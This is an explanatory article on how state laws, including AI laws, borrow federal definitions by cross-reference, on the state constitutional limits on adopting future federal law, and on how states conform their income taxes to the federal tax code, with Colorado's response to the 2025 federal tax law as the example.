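# Federal Definitions in State AI Laws: Borrowing, Its Constitutional Limits and Its Effects on Enforcement

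## How a state law borrows a federal definition

Each U.S. state legislature writes its own laws, and most modern laws contain a list of definitions. A law's scope depends on these definitions. If a state requires employers to tell job applicants that artificial intelligence (AI) has screened them, the requirement covers only what that state defines as AI, and a neighboring state may define it differently.

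Suppose a company sells a program that scores applicants by a formula its engineers wrote by hand. The program is covered in a state that defines AI as any software that makes recommendations, but not in one that defines it as software that learns from data. The company's lawyers must therefore check the same program against each state's definition, and check again whenever a legislature amends its text.

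Congress has already defined many of the terms that states need, including AI, which it defined in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition appears in the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). A state legislature can borrow it instead of writing its own, usually through a cross-reference, a clause that gives a term the meaning it has in a named federal law. Lawyers also call this incorporation by reference. State tax, drug, securities and food laws have long used cross-references extensively. Small differences in the clause's wording determine who can change the state's law afterwards.

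### Five ways to write the clause

A drafter who wants the federal AI definition in a state bill has at least five ways to get it there.

| Form | The clause | Who can change the meaning later |
|---|---|---|
| Copied definition | "Artificial intelligence" means a machine-based system that … (and so on, with the federal wording typed out in full) | The state legislature |
| Static reference | "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning given in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) as that provision read on January 1, 2026 | The state legislature |
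| Dynamic reference | "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning given in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), including any later amendment | Congress, until the state legislature rewrites the clause |
| Undated reference | "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning given in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Either, depending on how a court reads the clause |
| Dynamic reference with a power to object | The dynamic clause, plus: "unless the attorney general objects to the amendment by published order within 60 days" | Congress, subject to a state official's veto |

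When a state copies a federal definition into its own statute, the state's text does not change if Congress later amends the federal one. State judges may consult federal rulings on the same words, but the clause does not require them to.

A static reference also leaves the state legislature in control of the definition. The main difference is that the reader has to find an old version of the federal law. For example, the Iowa Legislature's *References to federal statutes*, a section of the state's securities statute in the 2026 Iowa Code, lists fourteen federal laws and adopts them "as in effect on January 1, 2015". An Iowa lawyer who reads that section today needs the 2015 text of all fourteen.

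Texas took the opposite approach in one chapter of its health and safety code, where every mention of a federal law means "the most current version" of that law (Public.Law, *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 507.003*). Texas legislators can repeal this clause at any time, but unless they do, changes to those federal laws apply in the chapter without a state vote, and perhaps without state officials noticing.

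When federal authorities add a substance to the federal list, many state drug laws add it to the state's list unless a state official objects in time. This power to object is a way of getting someone in the state to notice the change. The Washington State Legislature's *Federal law reference* reverses the default for one chapter of the state's agriculture code. In that chapter, references to federal statutes mean the statutes as they existed on June 7, 2018, or a later version that the state's agriculture department adopts by rule. State officials can keep a federal change out under both arrangements, but if they do nothing, the change takes effect under the drug laws, while the 2018 text remains in force in the Washington chapter.

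### What courts make of a reference without a date

An undated reference is the easiest of the five to write but the hardest to interpret, because the drafter hasn't specified whether later changes to the federal law apply. Courts apply an old rule of thumb. If the clause cites a specific statute by title or section number, they read it as adopting that statute as it stood when the legislature adopted the clause. If the clause refers to a general body of law, such as "the law of negligence", they read it as following that law as it changes. A California appeals court stated both parts of the rule in *In re Oluwa* (1989), in a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service.

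Under that rule, a definition that cites 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) looks about as specific as a reference can be, so later federal amendments should not change it. There is a stronger case that a definition covering AI "as federal law defines it" changes with federal law. Probably few legislators who vote for either wording have this difference in mind.

The rule made more sense when it originated. *Repairing the Reference Canon* (Hartnett, 2025) traces it to a time when no federal code existed and judges worked from volumes that printed each year's acts in order. A judge who met a reference in an 1832 act to an 1815 act could take down the 1815 volume and read the two acts together, without searching for amendments passed in between. The first edition of J. G. Sutherland's treatise on statutes, published in 1891, accordingly treated every reference as frozen. The second edition, in 1904, introduced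 the exception for general references.

Reading a law's terms as they were defined when it was passed can produce strange results. Under an 1887 Illinois law, officials drew up jury lists from the state's "electors". Women in Illinois won the vote in 1913, but in 1925 the Illinois Supreme Court still kept them off the jury lists, reasoning that the legislature had meant electors as the law defined them in 1887.

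The US Supreme Court restated the rule in 2019 and relied on it again in *Brown v. United States* (2024). That case concerned a federal law that lengthens prison sentences for people with earlier drug convictions and defines the relevant drugs by citing section 102 of the Controlled Substances Act. Federal officials update the drug lists behind that section every year. A defendant argued that the citation was a general reference, so the lists in force at the time of his federal crime should apply. The majority disagreed, finding it hard to see the citation as "anything but a specific reference". Applied strictly, the rule should then have frozen the lists as they stood in 1986, when Congress wrote the citation. But Hartnett points out that nobody in the case argued for the 1986 lists. The justices and the parties disagreed only about which later year's list to use. That is fairly good evidence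 that lawyers no longer believe specific references are frozen, even though they still recite the rule.

Hartnett would drop that half and presume that every reference includes later amendments. But the proposal covers federal statutes and federal court rules, and Hartnett concedes that the older reading may still suit states whose constitutions restrict amending one statute through another. State courts decide how to read state laws, and many still follow the traditional rule.

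Adding the words "as amended" does not reliably make a state law follow later federal amendments. In *State v. Gill* (1992), the Ohio Supreme Court considered a state crime that depended on the federal food stamp law "as amended". Congress had revised the food stamp law before Ohio passed its statute in 1983, and the court took the phrase to cover only those revisions. It quoted another court's remark that "as defined" and "as amended" are in the past tense. That grammatical argument is weak, but the court also presumed that the legislature had acted lawfully, and a reference to future federal law would have raised a constitutional question. A 1987 Nebraska opinion on a motorcycle helmet bill warned that the same phrase could be challenged as too indefinite, since the bill did not identify which amendment of the federal helmet standard it meant. The opinion added that the phrase would be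 unconstitutional if it covered amendments made after the bill passed. A drafter who wants a dynamic reference does better with wording like that of California's securities code, which adopts several federal acts "as amended before or after the effective date of this law".

Many legislatures have also reversed the frozen rule through interpretation acts, which set general rules for reading all of a state's statutes. Minnesota has had one since 1941. Under it, an act that adopts another law by reference "also adopts by reference any subsequent amendments of such other law", unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise.

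States differ on whether such an act covers references to federal definitions. Maryland's version, as printed in Justia's *MD. General Provisions Code § 1-209*, covers references to the state code "or to any other law", which seems broad enough to include an act of Congress. Iowa, in the Iowa Legislature's *References to other statutes*, and Washington, in the Washington State Legislature's *Construction of statutes*, limit theirs to other statutes "of this state". Oregon's act has no such limit in its text, but a case note in Public.Law's *ORS 174.060* records a 1997 appeals decision that it does not apply to references to non-Oregon law. The Arizona Legislature's *Adopting statute by reference; subsequent amendments* and FindLaw's *Texas Government Code* both use the words "a statute", so whether those acts cover federal law is arguable from the text alone.

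So two states can pass the same undated clause, citing the same paragraph of federal law, and have different definitions after Congress amends that paragraph. Based only on the wording of the states' interpretation acts, Maryland's definition would follow the amendment, while Iowa's would stay unchanged under the traditional rule.

### Why legislatures borrow, and what goes wrong

The oldest reason for borrowing is to save space. New Mexico's supreme court explained in 1924, in a passage that USLegal's *Reference Statute Law and Legal Definition* quotes, that such references avoid burdening the statute books with repetition. This reason has lost most of its importance now that copying a paragraph takes a few clicks. A legislature that wants only Congress's present wording can paste it into its own law.

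Uniformity is the better reason to borrow a federal definition. If thirty states want a common definition, none can produce one alone, and negotiating one among their legislatures would take years. By referring to federal law, they can share a definition without negotiating it. *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Dorf, 2008) lists uniformity among the benefits of references that change with their source, along with less lawmaking work and sometimes better rules. The drawback it identifies is that one lawmaking body delegates power to another. Static references provide much less uniformity than they appear to, because states that adopt the same federal text as of different dates will have different definitions if Congress amends it between those dates.

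Legislators also borrow to get words that courts have already interpreted. A column in Capitol Weekly says California drafters look to federal and other states' laws because a statute that works well elsewhere may save them from having to "re-create the wheel". The courts' interpretations come with the words, even if the state does not want them. In 2013, California's legislature rewrote section 25401 of the Corporations Code, the state's ban on fraud in selling securities, to match Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule on securities fraud. Federal courts require a plaintiff under that rule to prove that the seller knew of the wrongdoing. The state's financial regulator told legislators that the change had inadvertently made cases harder to prove and that California judges might begin to follow the federal reading, according to the California Senate Committee on Banking and Financial Institutions'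 *Bill Analysis* (2015).

The legislature restored the old wording in 2015. *Section 25401* (2017), a blog post on California corporate law, adds that the old wording was also modelled on a federal provision, section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933. Legislators had replaced one federal model with another, apparently without realising it. The state law copied the federal wording without cross-referencing it, so a copied definition does not shut out federal case law either.

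The usual problem with a cross-reference is that it becomes outdated. Congress can repeal, renumber or rewrite a provision without knowing which state laws refer to it, and nobody in the state has the job of checking. California's securities code is again an example. Its section 25018 defined the names of five federal statutes, including the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which regulated the corporate owners of gas and electric companies. Congress repealed that act in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In 2013 another post on the same blog, *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional*, pointed out that the California definition was still there nearly eight years later.

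AB 1517, the California bill that restored the fraud section, also struck the 1935 act from section 25018, effective January 1, 2016, according to the amendment note in LegalFix's *Section 25018*. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, current to January 2025, names only the four surviving statutes. The correction came more than ten years after the act's repeal. LegiScan's *CA AB1517* records a final Assembly vote of 79 to 0, so the delay looks like inattention rather than disagreement.

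Other states still refer to the 1935 act. Iowa's list of fourteen federal laws includes it "as in effect on January 1, 2015", though by then it had been out of effect for almost a decade. Iowa legislators amended the section that year but left the act in. Minnesota's *References to Federal Statutes* has much the same list in the same order, which suggests that both states copied it, including the outdated reference, from the model securities law that Iowa's chapter is named after.

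An outdated entry in a list of names does little harm, but a repeal matters more when a duty or penalty depends on the missing text. Under the frozen reading, the state law keeps the repealed wording, as the New Mexico court held in 1924. Under the moving reading, the effect is less clear, and the reference may "point to thin air", a phrase Hartnett quotes from a federal appeals decision. Hartnett suggests using the last version in force before the repeal. Renumbering also causes problems. The Washington Code Reviser's Office's *Bill Drafting Guide* advises against citing a definition by its subsection number, because the legislature must then amend the citation every time the numbering changes. That advice concerns references within Washington's own code, but a state AI law that cites paragraph (3) of section 9401 runs the same risk, and Congress controls the numbering.

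Borrowing can also make the law harder for readers to find. Route Fifty's *Key Parts of US Laws are Hard for the Public to Find* (2022) describes court cases in Rhode Island and Indiana, over fire protection and power lines, in which lawyers and judges could not obtain the outside standards that state law required companies to follow. The problem is less serious with federal statutes because they are free online, though finding an old version still takes some effort.

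### Two constitutional limits

State constitutions can limit a state's choice among the five forms. They give the power to make laws to the legislature, and under the state nondelegation doctrine a legislature may not hand that power to another body. A dynamic reference can look like such a transfer, and California judges relied partly on this objection in 1975 when they overturned a fisherman's conviction for exceeding a tuna limit. The US Constitution has a nondelegation doctrine too, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute under it since 1935 (Postell 2021, *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines*).

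The other limit, preemption, comes from federal law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces a state law if Congress has provided for that or if the two conflict. Borrowing a federal definition does not exempt a state law from preemption, because a state can use Congress's exact words for AI and still impose duties that Congress has displaced.

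## Whether a state legislature may adopt federal law not yet written

The objection to a dynamic reference under the state nondelegation doctrine is that it lets Congress or a federal agency change what a state law means, perhaps decades after the legislature passed it, without any state legislator voting.

Suppose a state requires employers to disclose when they use AI to screen applicants, and defines AI by a dynamic reference to 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). If Congress then widens that paragraph to include simple scoring formulas, employers who screen applicants with them have a new duty under state law, although state legislators never considered whether those formulas should require disclosure. Congress probably didn't consider it either, since it would have amended the definition for federal programs. A copied definition or a static reference avoids the problem because legislators can read the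 exact words before they vote.

The usual reply is that the legislature did make a choice, which was to follow federal law. Its members knew that federal law changes, and they preferred a definition that changes with it to one they would have to update themselves. They can also repeal the reference at any time, so Congress has only as much influence as the state continues to allow.

A state that adopts future federal amendments never loses control of its law for good, but those amendments take effect without a vote in its legislature. To reject one, the legislature has to pass a bill and get the governor to sign it, and until then the amendment is part of state law. If legislators are evenly split over a wider federal definition of AI, they could never have adopted it themselves, and they can't remove it either.

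State courts have dealt with the objection in four ways. Some strike the law down. Some uphold it because the outside body's decision has significance apart from the state law that relies on it. Others save the law by reading the reference as covering only the law in force when the legislature acted. A few opinions suggest that a reference that includes later changes could stand if the state kept safeguards, such as review by a state official.

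### Oklahoma's wage rates

Oklahoma's 1965 law on public construction required contractors to pay at least the prevailing wage, the usual hourly rate for similar work in the area. The state's elected labor commissioner set the rates and heard objections to them, and anyone still dissatisfied could go to state court. In 1981 the legislature amended the law to require the commissioner to adopt the rates that the US Department of Labor sets for federally financed construction. The commissioner could then set rates only for jobs or areas that the federal department had not covered.

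Late in 1994 Oklahoma City noticed that the rates had risen dramatically over about two months. The city's airport trust asked the commissioner, Brenda Reneau, to review them, and she answered that the law gave her no authority to look into errors in the federal figures. The city sued and won. In *City of Oklahoma City v. State ex rel. Oklahoma Dept. of Labor* (1995), a majority of the Supreme Court of Oklahoma found that the legislature had declared a policy but had set no standard for the federal department to follow in working out a rate. The federal officials were also less answerable to Oklahoma's voters than an elected commissioner, and a city that thought a rate was wrong could not challenge it in any Oklahoma forum.

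The first of these reasons would apply to almost any dynamic reference, because a state legislature cannot instruct Congress or a federal department. The lack of a forum is a narrower objection. A wage rate can be wrong, and Oklahoma had left nobody able to correct it, but an amended definition is a policy choice that no hearing could show to be inaccurate.

Of the 31 states that then had prevailing wage laws, only Oklahoma relied on the federal department as the sole source of its rates. Arkansas had tried something similar, but its supreme court struck down the law in 1956. Connecticut's labor commissioner could either adopt the federal rate or hold a hearing to set one, while Oregon's could use the federal rate only where local data were missing. Nobody had challenged either arrangement in court.

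The Oklahoma ruling struck down the state's whole wage law. Without the federal rates, no official had authority to set a rate where the federal department had already acted, so the justices concluded that the remaining sections could not work on their own. The attorney general warned that "hundreds" of workers' claims depended on the law. On rehearing, the court protected the wage clauses in contracts signed before its decision but did not revive the law. The *2014 Oklahoma Statutes* still marked the entire act as unconstitutional nineteen years later.

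### Pennsylvania's "most recent edition"

Pennsylvania's highest court gave a full answer to the argument that following an outside text is itself a state choice, though the text in that case was private rather than federal. The state's workers' compensation law let an employer ask a doctor to rate an injured worker's impairment, and required the doctor to use "the most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association (AMA), a private organisation of physicians. A worker rated below 50% moved from total to partial disability, and benefits for partial disability stop after 500 weeks.

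The legislature passed this rule in 1996, when the guide was in its fourth edition. Mary Ann Protz injured a knee at work in 2007, and in 2011 a doctor using the sixth edition, from 2008, rated the impairment at 10%. Protz's employer, a school district, argued that the legislature had made a policy decision to apply up-to-date medical knowledge. In *Mary Ann Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania dismissed this argument as a tautology. Under it, a legislature could satisfy the rule against giving away lawmaking power by deciding to give that power away.

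That answers the argument in its broadest form, but it doesn't show that every outside reference is invalid. Pennsylvania's constitution lets the legislature leave a good deal of discretion to others, as long as it makes the basic policy choices itself and sets standards that guide and restrain the body it relies on. The law placed no such limits on the AMA, which could have written a formula that put nearly every worker above 50%, or nearly none, and issued new editions every ten years or every ten weeks. Nor did the law require the AMA to hold hearings, take public comments or explain its methods in a form that a court could review. The majority had no reason to think that the AMA had misused its position, but considered this irrelevant.

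The majority also said that the law would have failed even if the AMA had been a government body, so the decision matters for references to federal law. It said that a legislature may adopt standards that already exist, but may not adopt later changes "sight unseen" without criteria to restrain whoever makes them. Congress debates and votes in public, so a reference to a federal statute is less open to the charge of secrecy. But Pennsylvania cannot restrain Congress or the AMA, so on the court's reasoning a dynamic reference to a federal definition would be at real risk there.

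The legislature fixed the law in October 2018, sixteen months after the ruling. The new section names the sixth edition, second printing, and lowers the threshold for total disability from 50% to 35%. Injured workers then challenged the section for the opposite reason, arguing that a fixed edition may go out of date. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania rejected that argument in *Sherri M. Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service* on August 31, 2026, as it had in 2019 and in dozens of unreported decisions since 2022. It reasoned that the legislature had used its own judgment by naming an edition and had delegated nothing.

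Under the repaired law, the legislature chose the edition, but the result is much the same for someone like Protz, whose 10% rating is also below the new threshold. If the AMA publishes a seventh edition, doctors in these cases will keep using the sixth until the legislature changes the law.

### Michigan and the FDA's approval

A 1995 Michigan law protected drug companies from product liability lawsuits by requiring courts to treat a drug as not defective if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it and the company had sold and labeled it in compliance with that approval. The protection did not apply if the company had bribed an FDA official or withheld required information from the agency. People who had taken the diet drugs known as fen-phen sued the makers, arguing that the law gave Michigan's legislative power to the FDA. Two trial judges reached opposite conclusions,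 and the state's court of appeals sided with the patients.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Judith H Robards v Joyce E Kaferle MD* (2003), usually cited as *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham*, reversed that ruling by six votes to one. The majority reasoned that the FDA approves drugs for its own purposes, regardless of how Michigan uses its decisions. The FDA's finding that a drug is safe and effective therefore has "independent significance", and the Michigan legislature alone decided its legal effect in Michigan courts. The opinion compares this with ordinary references to outside measurements. For example, Michigan law opens the polls at 7 a.m., but this does not mean that the Naval Observatory, which keeps the official time, makes Michigan's election law.

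On this reasoning, Oklahoma's wage law would probably have survived, because the US Department of Labor calculates its rates for federally financed construction and Oklahoma merely attached a consequence to the result. The Michigan majority even overruled a 1951 decision in which the court had struck down a law that let a newspaper publish legal notices only if the US Post Office had admitted it to second-class mail.

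New Mexico's supreme court had also relied on independent significance in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996), which upheld a law requiring doctors to use the most recent edition of the AMA guide. The supreme courts of Michigan and Pennsylvania both cite the case. In Pennsylvania, however, a requirement to use the "most recent edition" of the same guide is void.

Justice Marilyn Kelly, dissenting in the Michigan case, accepted the comparison with the Naval Observatory but refused to extend it to drugs. She reasoned that the method of measuring time stays the same, whereas the FDA's standards change with the science, so legislators in 1995 could not have known what standards the agency would apply later. The majority replied that the stability of an outside finding is irrelevant. It added that the Michigan law depends only on whether the FDA had approved a drug when it left the company's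 control, so a later reversal by the FDA could not affect a batch already sold.

Kelly was right to look for a limit, because nearly every federal amendment would pass the independent significance test. Congress hardly ever amends a statute for the sake of a state law that refers to it. The majority seems to have noticed this, since it confined its ruling to laws that attach consequences to an outside finding of fact. It distinguished laws that import another jurisdiction's rule for Michigan courts to apply, and did not decide whether those laws may follow later changes to that rule.

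A borrowed definition of AI is a rule of that kind. It defines a word in state law and contains no finding about any particular product. The Michigan decision would better support a state law that gave companies some benefit for having a system that federal officials had examined and approved.

### Reading the reference as static

In *Radecki* (1994), Michigan's court of appeals held that if a Michigan statute adopts a federal law and Congress later amends that law, the courts are "constitutionally required" to keep applying the original federal text. The majority in the later fen-phen case declined to say whether that was correct. The Ohio Supreme Court's 1992 food stamp decision rested partly on the same constitutional concern.

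This approach can appeal to judges because it upholds the state law and leaves the legislature's power intact. But it makes the law harder for readers to follow, because nothing in either law will show that an older version of the federal text governs.

The approach also depends on wording that a judge can plausibly read as static. In the Pennsylvania case, an intermediate court tried to save the law by sending Protz's claim back for a new rating under the fourth edition, which was current when the legislature acted in 1996. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected this reading. The majority wrote that it "beggars belief" that legislators would have written "most recent edition" when they meant the fourth, especially since another part of the same statute named the fourth edition. The court struck the whole section because the 50% threshold could not be applied without a method for measuring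 impairment.

An undated reference to a federal definition may survive a constitutional challenge because a court can read it to mean the version in force when the state law was enacted, but then the state loses any updating it wanted. If the clause instead adopts the definition "including any later amendment", the legislature's intent is explicit, and a court cannot read the clause as static if it thinks the constitution forbids the updating.

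### State review as a safeguard

Pennsylvania's courts had upheld other transfers of power because of the procedures that came with them. In 1975 they approved a law on nursing home loans that required the responsible agency to give public notice of its proposed rules. In another case that year they let trial judges decide whether local taxes were excessive, partly because judges must explain their rulings, which can be appealed. Both cases concerned bodies inside the state, so they only indirectly support the idea that safeguards could make a reference to federal law valid.

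In a separate opinion in *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)*, Chief Justice Saylor (2017) agreed that Pennsylvania could not adopt future medical texts in a scheme affecting people's substantial rights, "at least in the absence of" ongoing legislative or administrative review. That qualification leaves room for a statute to adopt future changes to an outside text if a state official reviews them. Connecticut's wage law worked roughly this way, since its commissioner could decline the federal rate and hold a hearing instead. So do the state drug laws that give an official the power to object.

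The law professor Jim Rossi developed this idea in 2016 into a case against any blanket ban on dynamic references to federal law. Courts that impose a ban say they are protecting the separation of powers, which is meant to keep lawmaking transparent, accountable and free of arbitrary decisions. Rossi argues that a ban imposed in advance does not follow from those aims, and that two practices serve them better. A state agency can stand between the federal change and state law, so that voters have a state official to hold responsible. State courts can also review the result afterwards, closely examining whether the federal standard is arbitrary as the state applies it.

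Oklahoma's law would have failed on both counts, since Reneau could not review the rates and no state court could hear a challenge to them. Rossi's approach would therefore have reached the same result, but would explain it better than a rule against adopting any future federal law. It would also treat Oklahoma and Connecticut differently, which seems right.

The two practices are less equal when the federal source is a statute. A federal agency usually explains its decisions, and a state judge can examine the explanation. Congress need not give reasons when it amends a definition, so a judge would have little to review. For the federal AI definition, nearly all the protection would have to come from the state official, whose power to object would do little if nobody were watching for amendments.

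### New York's clause on incorporation by reference

Article III, section 16 of the New York constitution, published by the New York State Senate as *Existing law not to be made applicable by reference*, forbids an act from making an existing law part of itself "except by inserting it in such act". In an early decision on the clause, a court explained that legislators might otherwise vote for a bill without knowing the laws it referred to.

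The Oklahoma and Pennsylvania courts objected to federal changes made after the vote, whereas New York's clause concerns the text legislators had in front of them when they voted. A static reference satisfies the usual rule on delegation, because the federal text is already fixed, but legislators who adopt one still approve words that do not appear in the bill. Taken literally, the clause means that a New York drafter can safely borrow a federal definition only by copying it into the bill.

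*Darweger v. Staats* (1935) is the leading case applying the clause. In 1933 Congress allowed industries to write codes of fair competition, which became binding on interstate business once the President approved them. New York then passed a law that applied each code to business inside the state as soon as the secretary of state had a certified copy on file. Every violation was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500 a day. A coal dealer in Binghamton, who did business only within the state, faced prosecution for ignoring the minimum prices that an industry body had set under the coal code.

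New York's highest court ruled for the dealer on two grounds. First, the legislature had given away its power by letting outsiders decide whether there was an emergency in the coal trade, whether to fix prices and at what level. Chief Judge Crane asked whether the legislature could adopt a law of Massachusetts, Connecticut or California in this way, and plainly thought it could not. Second, the law violated the state constitution's clause on incorporation by reference, which the court applied to federal codes as well as state laws. The clause was then section 17. According to a note in Justia's *New York Constitution*, a constitutional convention renumbered it in 1938.

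*Darweger* involved many of the features most likely to trouble a court, including price fixing by an industry body, criminal penalties and a legislature that had never examined the coal trade. Crane also wrote that judges should not be rigid about legislative power when legislatures had so much to do. It is therefore uncertain how far the ruling applies to a single borrowed definition.

Later New York law is less strict than the clause sounds. In *Town of Islip v. Cuomo*, the town challenged a state environmental law that relied on underground water zones drawn in a separate plan. The court found no evidence that anyone had ever revised those zones, and it treated whether the law could follow a revised plan as "essentially an academic question". It named *Darweger* as perhaps the best example of the clause defeating a statute, which suggests that strong examples are scarce. *Incorporation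 by Reference in New York State* (Liebman, 2021) describes several limits and exceptions that make the state's policy hard to follow.

The New York constitution makes an exception for income tax. The New York State Senate's *New York State Constitution* lists a section that authorises the legislature to define income for that tax by reference to federal laws. This express permission suggests that the drafters thought the ordinary rules would otherwise prevent this borrowing, and it does not cover laws about AI.

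### How often the objection succeeds

State courts do not regularly strike down laws for delegating too much, though these cases could give that impression. Surveys in the 1990s described a strong state doctrine. Gary Greco counted eighteen strict states in 1994, and Rossi counted twenty in 1999. Postell went back to the decisions behind those counts and found that in nine of Greco's eighteen strict states, the leading cases had upheld the law. Some of the other decisions were very old. Both surveys, for example, classed Virginia as strict because of a 1955 ruling about a board that regulated dry cleaners.

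Two larger studies of court decisions, both of which Postell describes, support this more modest picture. Jason Iuliano and Keith Whittington sampled state cases from every fifth year between 1940 and 2015 and found that challenges became more frequent and more successful until about 1980, then fell sharply in both number and success rate. Daniel Walters collected more than 4,000 state cases from 1830 to 2019 and sorted the states by the legal test their courts apply. States with stricter-sounding tests did not strike down laws at a significantly different rate.

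Postell therefore concentrates on cases since about 1980 and lists nine states with a fairly vigorous doctrine: Alaska, Florida, Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Vermont and West Virginia. Even in these states, successful challenges are rare, and most have involved laws that gave officials power with almost no guidance. Elsewhere, a vague statement of purpose is usually enough to uphold a law. Ohio's supreme court, for example, accepted aims such as "safety of persons" and the prevention of waste as enough guidance for officials deciding on drilling permits near coal mines.

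Ordinary delegation cases like Ohio's, however, are a poor guide to dynamic references. They ask whether a legislature gave a state agency enough direction. Postell treats borrowed definitions as a separate group, in which challenges have succeeded even in lenient states. The best illustration is *State v. Williams* (1978), in which the Arizona Supreme Court struck down a welfare fraud law because it depended on definitions in administrative rules, some of them federal, that officials could change after the legislature had acted. The court held that a state statute may not incorporate rules or statutes that federal bodies have yet to adopt. It added that ordinary delegations to Arizona's own agencies would usually stand.

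Oklahoma, which struck down its wage law for a similar reason, is on Postell's list of vigorous states, but Arizona is not. A drafter therefore can't tell from a state courts' leniency toward agencies whether they will accept future federal law.

### The states most active on AI

None of the six states most active on AI is among Postell's nine. California, Colorado, New York and Utah all accept broad delegations to state agencies, and Illinois now does too. Texas still applies a demanding test, but only to delegations to private bodies.

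New York has the most law directly on the point, and after *Darweger* and section 16 a copied definition is the safest choice there.

The Greco and Rossi surveys both put California in their most lenient group, where courts look mainly at whether an agency follows adequate procedures. The 1975 tuna decision, however, weighs against dynamic references. The legislature has not treated it as a general prohibition, since the state's securities code contains several such references. Because the case concerned a criminal conviction, it probably weighs more heavily against a dynamic definition in a criminal law than against one in a law about business disclosures.

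Illinois used to have a test that would have caused trouble for a dynamic definition of AI. Under *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), a law had to identify the persons and activities an administrator could regulate, the harm it aimed to prevent and the means available to prevent it. The legislature had to do "all that is practical" to identify the persons and activities itself, and a definition of AI determines which activities an AI law covers. In 1979, the Illinois Supreme Court used the test to strike down a law on check-cashing fees. By 1982 it was applying an older, looser standard, and Postell finds that *Stofer* has since dropped out of Illinois delegation cases. Neither test settles how a court should rule when the outside body is Congress.

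The most prominent Texas decision on delegation struck down a 1993 law that let cotton growers propose zones for eradicating the boll weevil, a beetle that feeds on cotton, and charge growers in those zones for the work. The Texas Supreme Court set out eight factors for judging delegations to private bodies, including whether a state agency can review the body's actions, whether the body has a financial interest and whether it can define crimes. A Texas AI law that followed a private organisation's future standards would have to meet that test. The court said the test does not apply to ordinary delegations to government agencies, and it did not address state laws that adopt future acts of Congress. Texas legislators evidently think such laws are allowed, since they wrote dynamic references to federal law into the state's health code.

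The decisions that Postell cites leave open whether Colorado or Utah may adopt a federal definition that Congress has not yet written. A judge in either state could reason from the lenient cases on state agencies, or could treat the adoption of future federal law as a separate question, as Arizona's court did.

If a court rules against any of these states, it could strike down more than the definition. Judges in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania threw out the surrounding provisions along with the reference, because what remained could not operate alone. An AI law is similarly vulnerable because its duties cannot apply without a definition of AI. Drafters can reduce that risk with a fallback sentence that adopts the federal text as of a stated date if a court rejects the adoption of later amendments.

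## Income tax: following the federal code automatically or by date

About two dozen states routinely adopt future federal law in their income taxes, despite any doubts courts have about the practice. The effects are also easiest to measure in tax, because state budget offices estimate the dollar effect of each federal change.

Most states that tax income start from a figure on the taxpayer's federal return. The taxpayer copies it onto the state return, makes the additions and subtractions that state law requires, and applies the state's rate. *How Does Federal-State Tax Conformity Work?*, from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, explains that starting from the federal figure makes the tax simpler to calculate and easier to enforce. CSG Midwest's *Conform or decouple?* (2026), an article for state legislators, adds that it reduces double taxation and lets states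 rely on federal court rulings about the same terms.

States also rely on federal auditors. Colorado's budget director warned in *Tax Policy Impacts from the Federal Reconciliation bill, H.R. 1* (Ferrandino, 2025) that the state's revenue department is poorly equipped to check federal taxable income if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not.

States mostly calculate individual income tax from one of two federal figures. Adjusted gross income is income before the standard deduction and most other personal deductions. Federal taxable income is what remains after them, so a state that starts there adopts more of the deductions that Congress creates. Ferrandino counted six states that start from federal taxable income, including Colorado.

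### Three ways to keep up with Congress

When a state borrows from the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, tax lawyers say that it "conforms" to the code. Rolling conformity is a dynamic reference, and static conformity is a static reference whose date the legislature can move forward. Under selective conformity, a state adopts federal provisions individually.

In July 2025, Ferrandino counted 24 states, about 60%, with rolling conformity for individual or corporate income tax. Only Colorado, Iowa, North Dakota and Oregon also used federal taxable income as the starting point for individuals, which left them the most exposed to changes in federal tax law.

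Some states do not fit neatly into these categories. According to the Council On State Taxation's *State Conformity With HR 1* (2026), a set of maps from a business group, Virginia has suspended its rolling conformity and fixed its date at December 31, 2025. Arkansas adopts only certain provisions, as of various dates. Michigan lets companies choose between the code of January 1, 2025 and the current one, and Pennsylvania's rolling conformity is the subject of a lawsuit.

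The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, tested all three methods. It created temporary deductions for tips, overtime pay, car loan interest and people over 65. It also let businesses deduct the cost of domestic research and new factories immediately instead of over many years. Many of these changes applied to 2025, a tax year already half over, and the research provision applied as far back as 2022 for some companies.

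### Colorado: a deficit without a vote

Trump signed the law three days into Colorado's fiscal year. Ferrandino's office estimated that the state would collect about $1.2 billion less that year, within a range of $986 million to $1.42 billion. Before the law, the office had expected the state to finish the year $41 million short of the reserve that state law requires, a gap the state could normally cover with unspent money. After the law, the office expected it to finish $955 million short.

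About $825 million of the loss was in corporate tax, which cut the year's corporate forecast by 36%. The loss was largest in the first year because the state had to count the effects of all of tax year 2025 and about half of 2026 in that year. The research deduction, including its retroactive part, would cost $225 million to $305 million that year but no more than $90 million the next.

Colorado legislators had already acted on one item, the overtime deduction. Under a bill from the 2025 regular session, taxpayers must add it back to their income starting in 2026. That limited the revenue loss to one tax year, at $180 million to $290 million.

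For the rest, Governor Jared Polis called a special session, which opened on August 21 with 33 measures to consider and a shortfall then estimated at $783 million, according to Colorado Politics (2025). It ended five days later. Colorado already required some taxpayers to add back a federal deduction for owners of businesses such as partnerships and sole proprietorships, but the rule was about to expire. BDO's *Colorado Becomes First State to Address OBBBA Changes* reports that one of the session's bills made it permanent. Ferrandino's office had estimated that the deduction would cost $220 million to $260 million in the following fiscal year.

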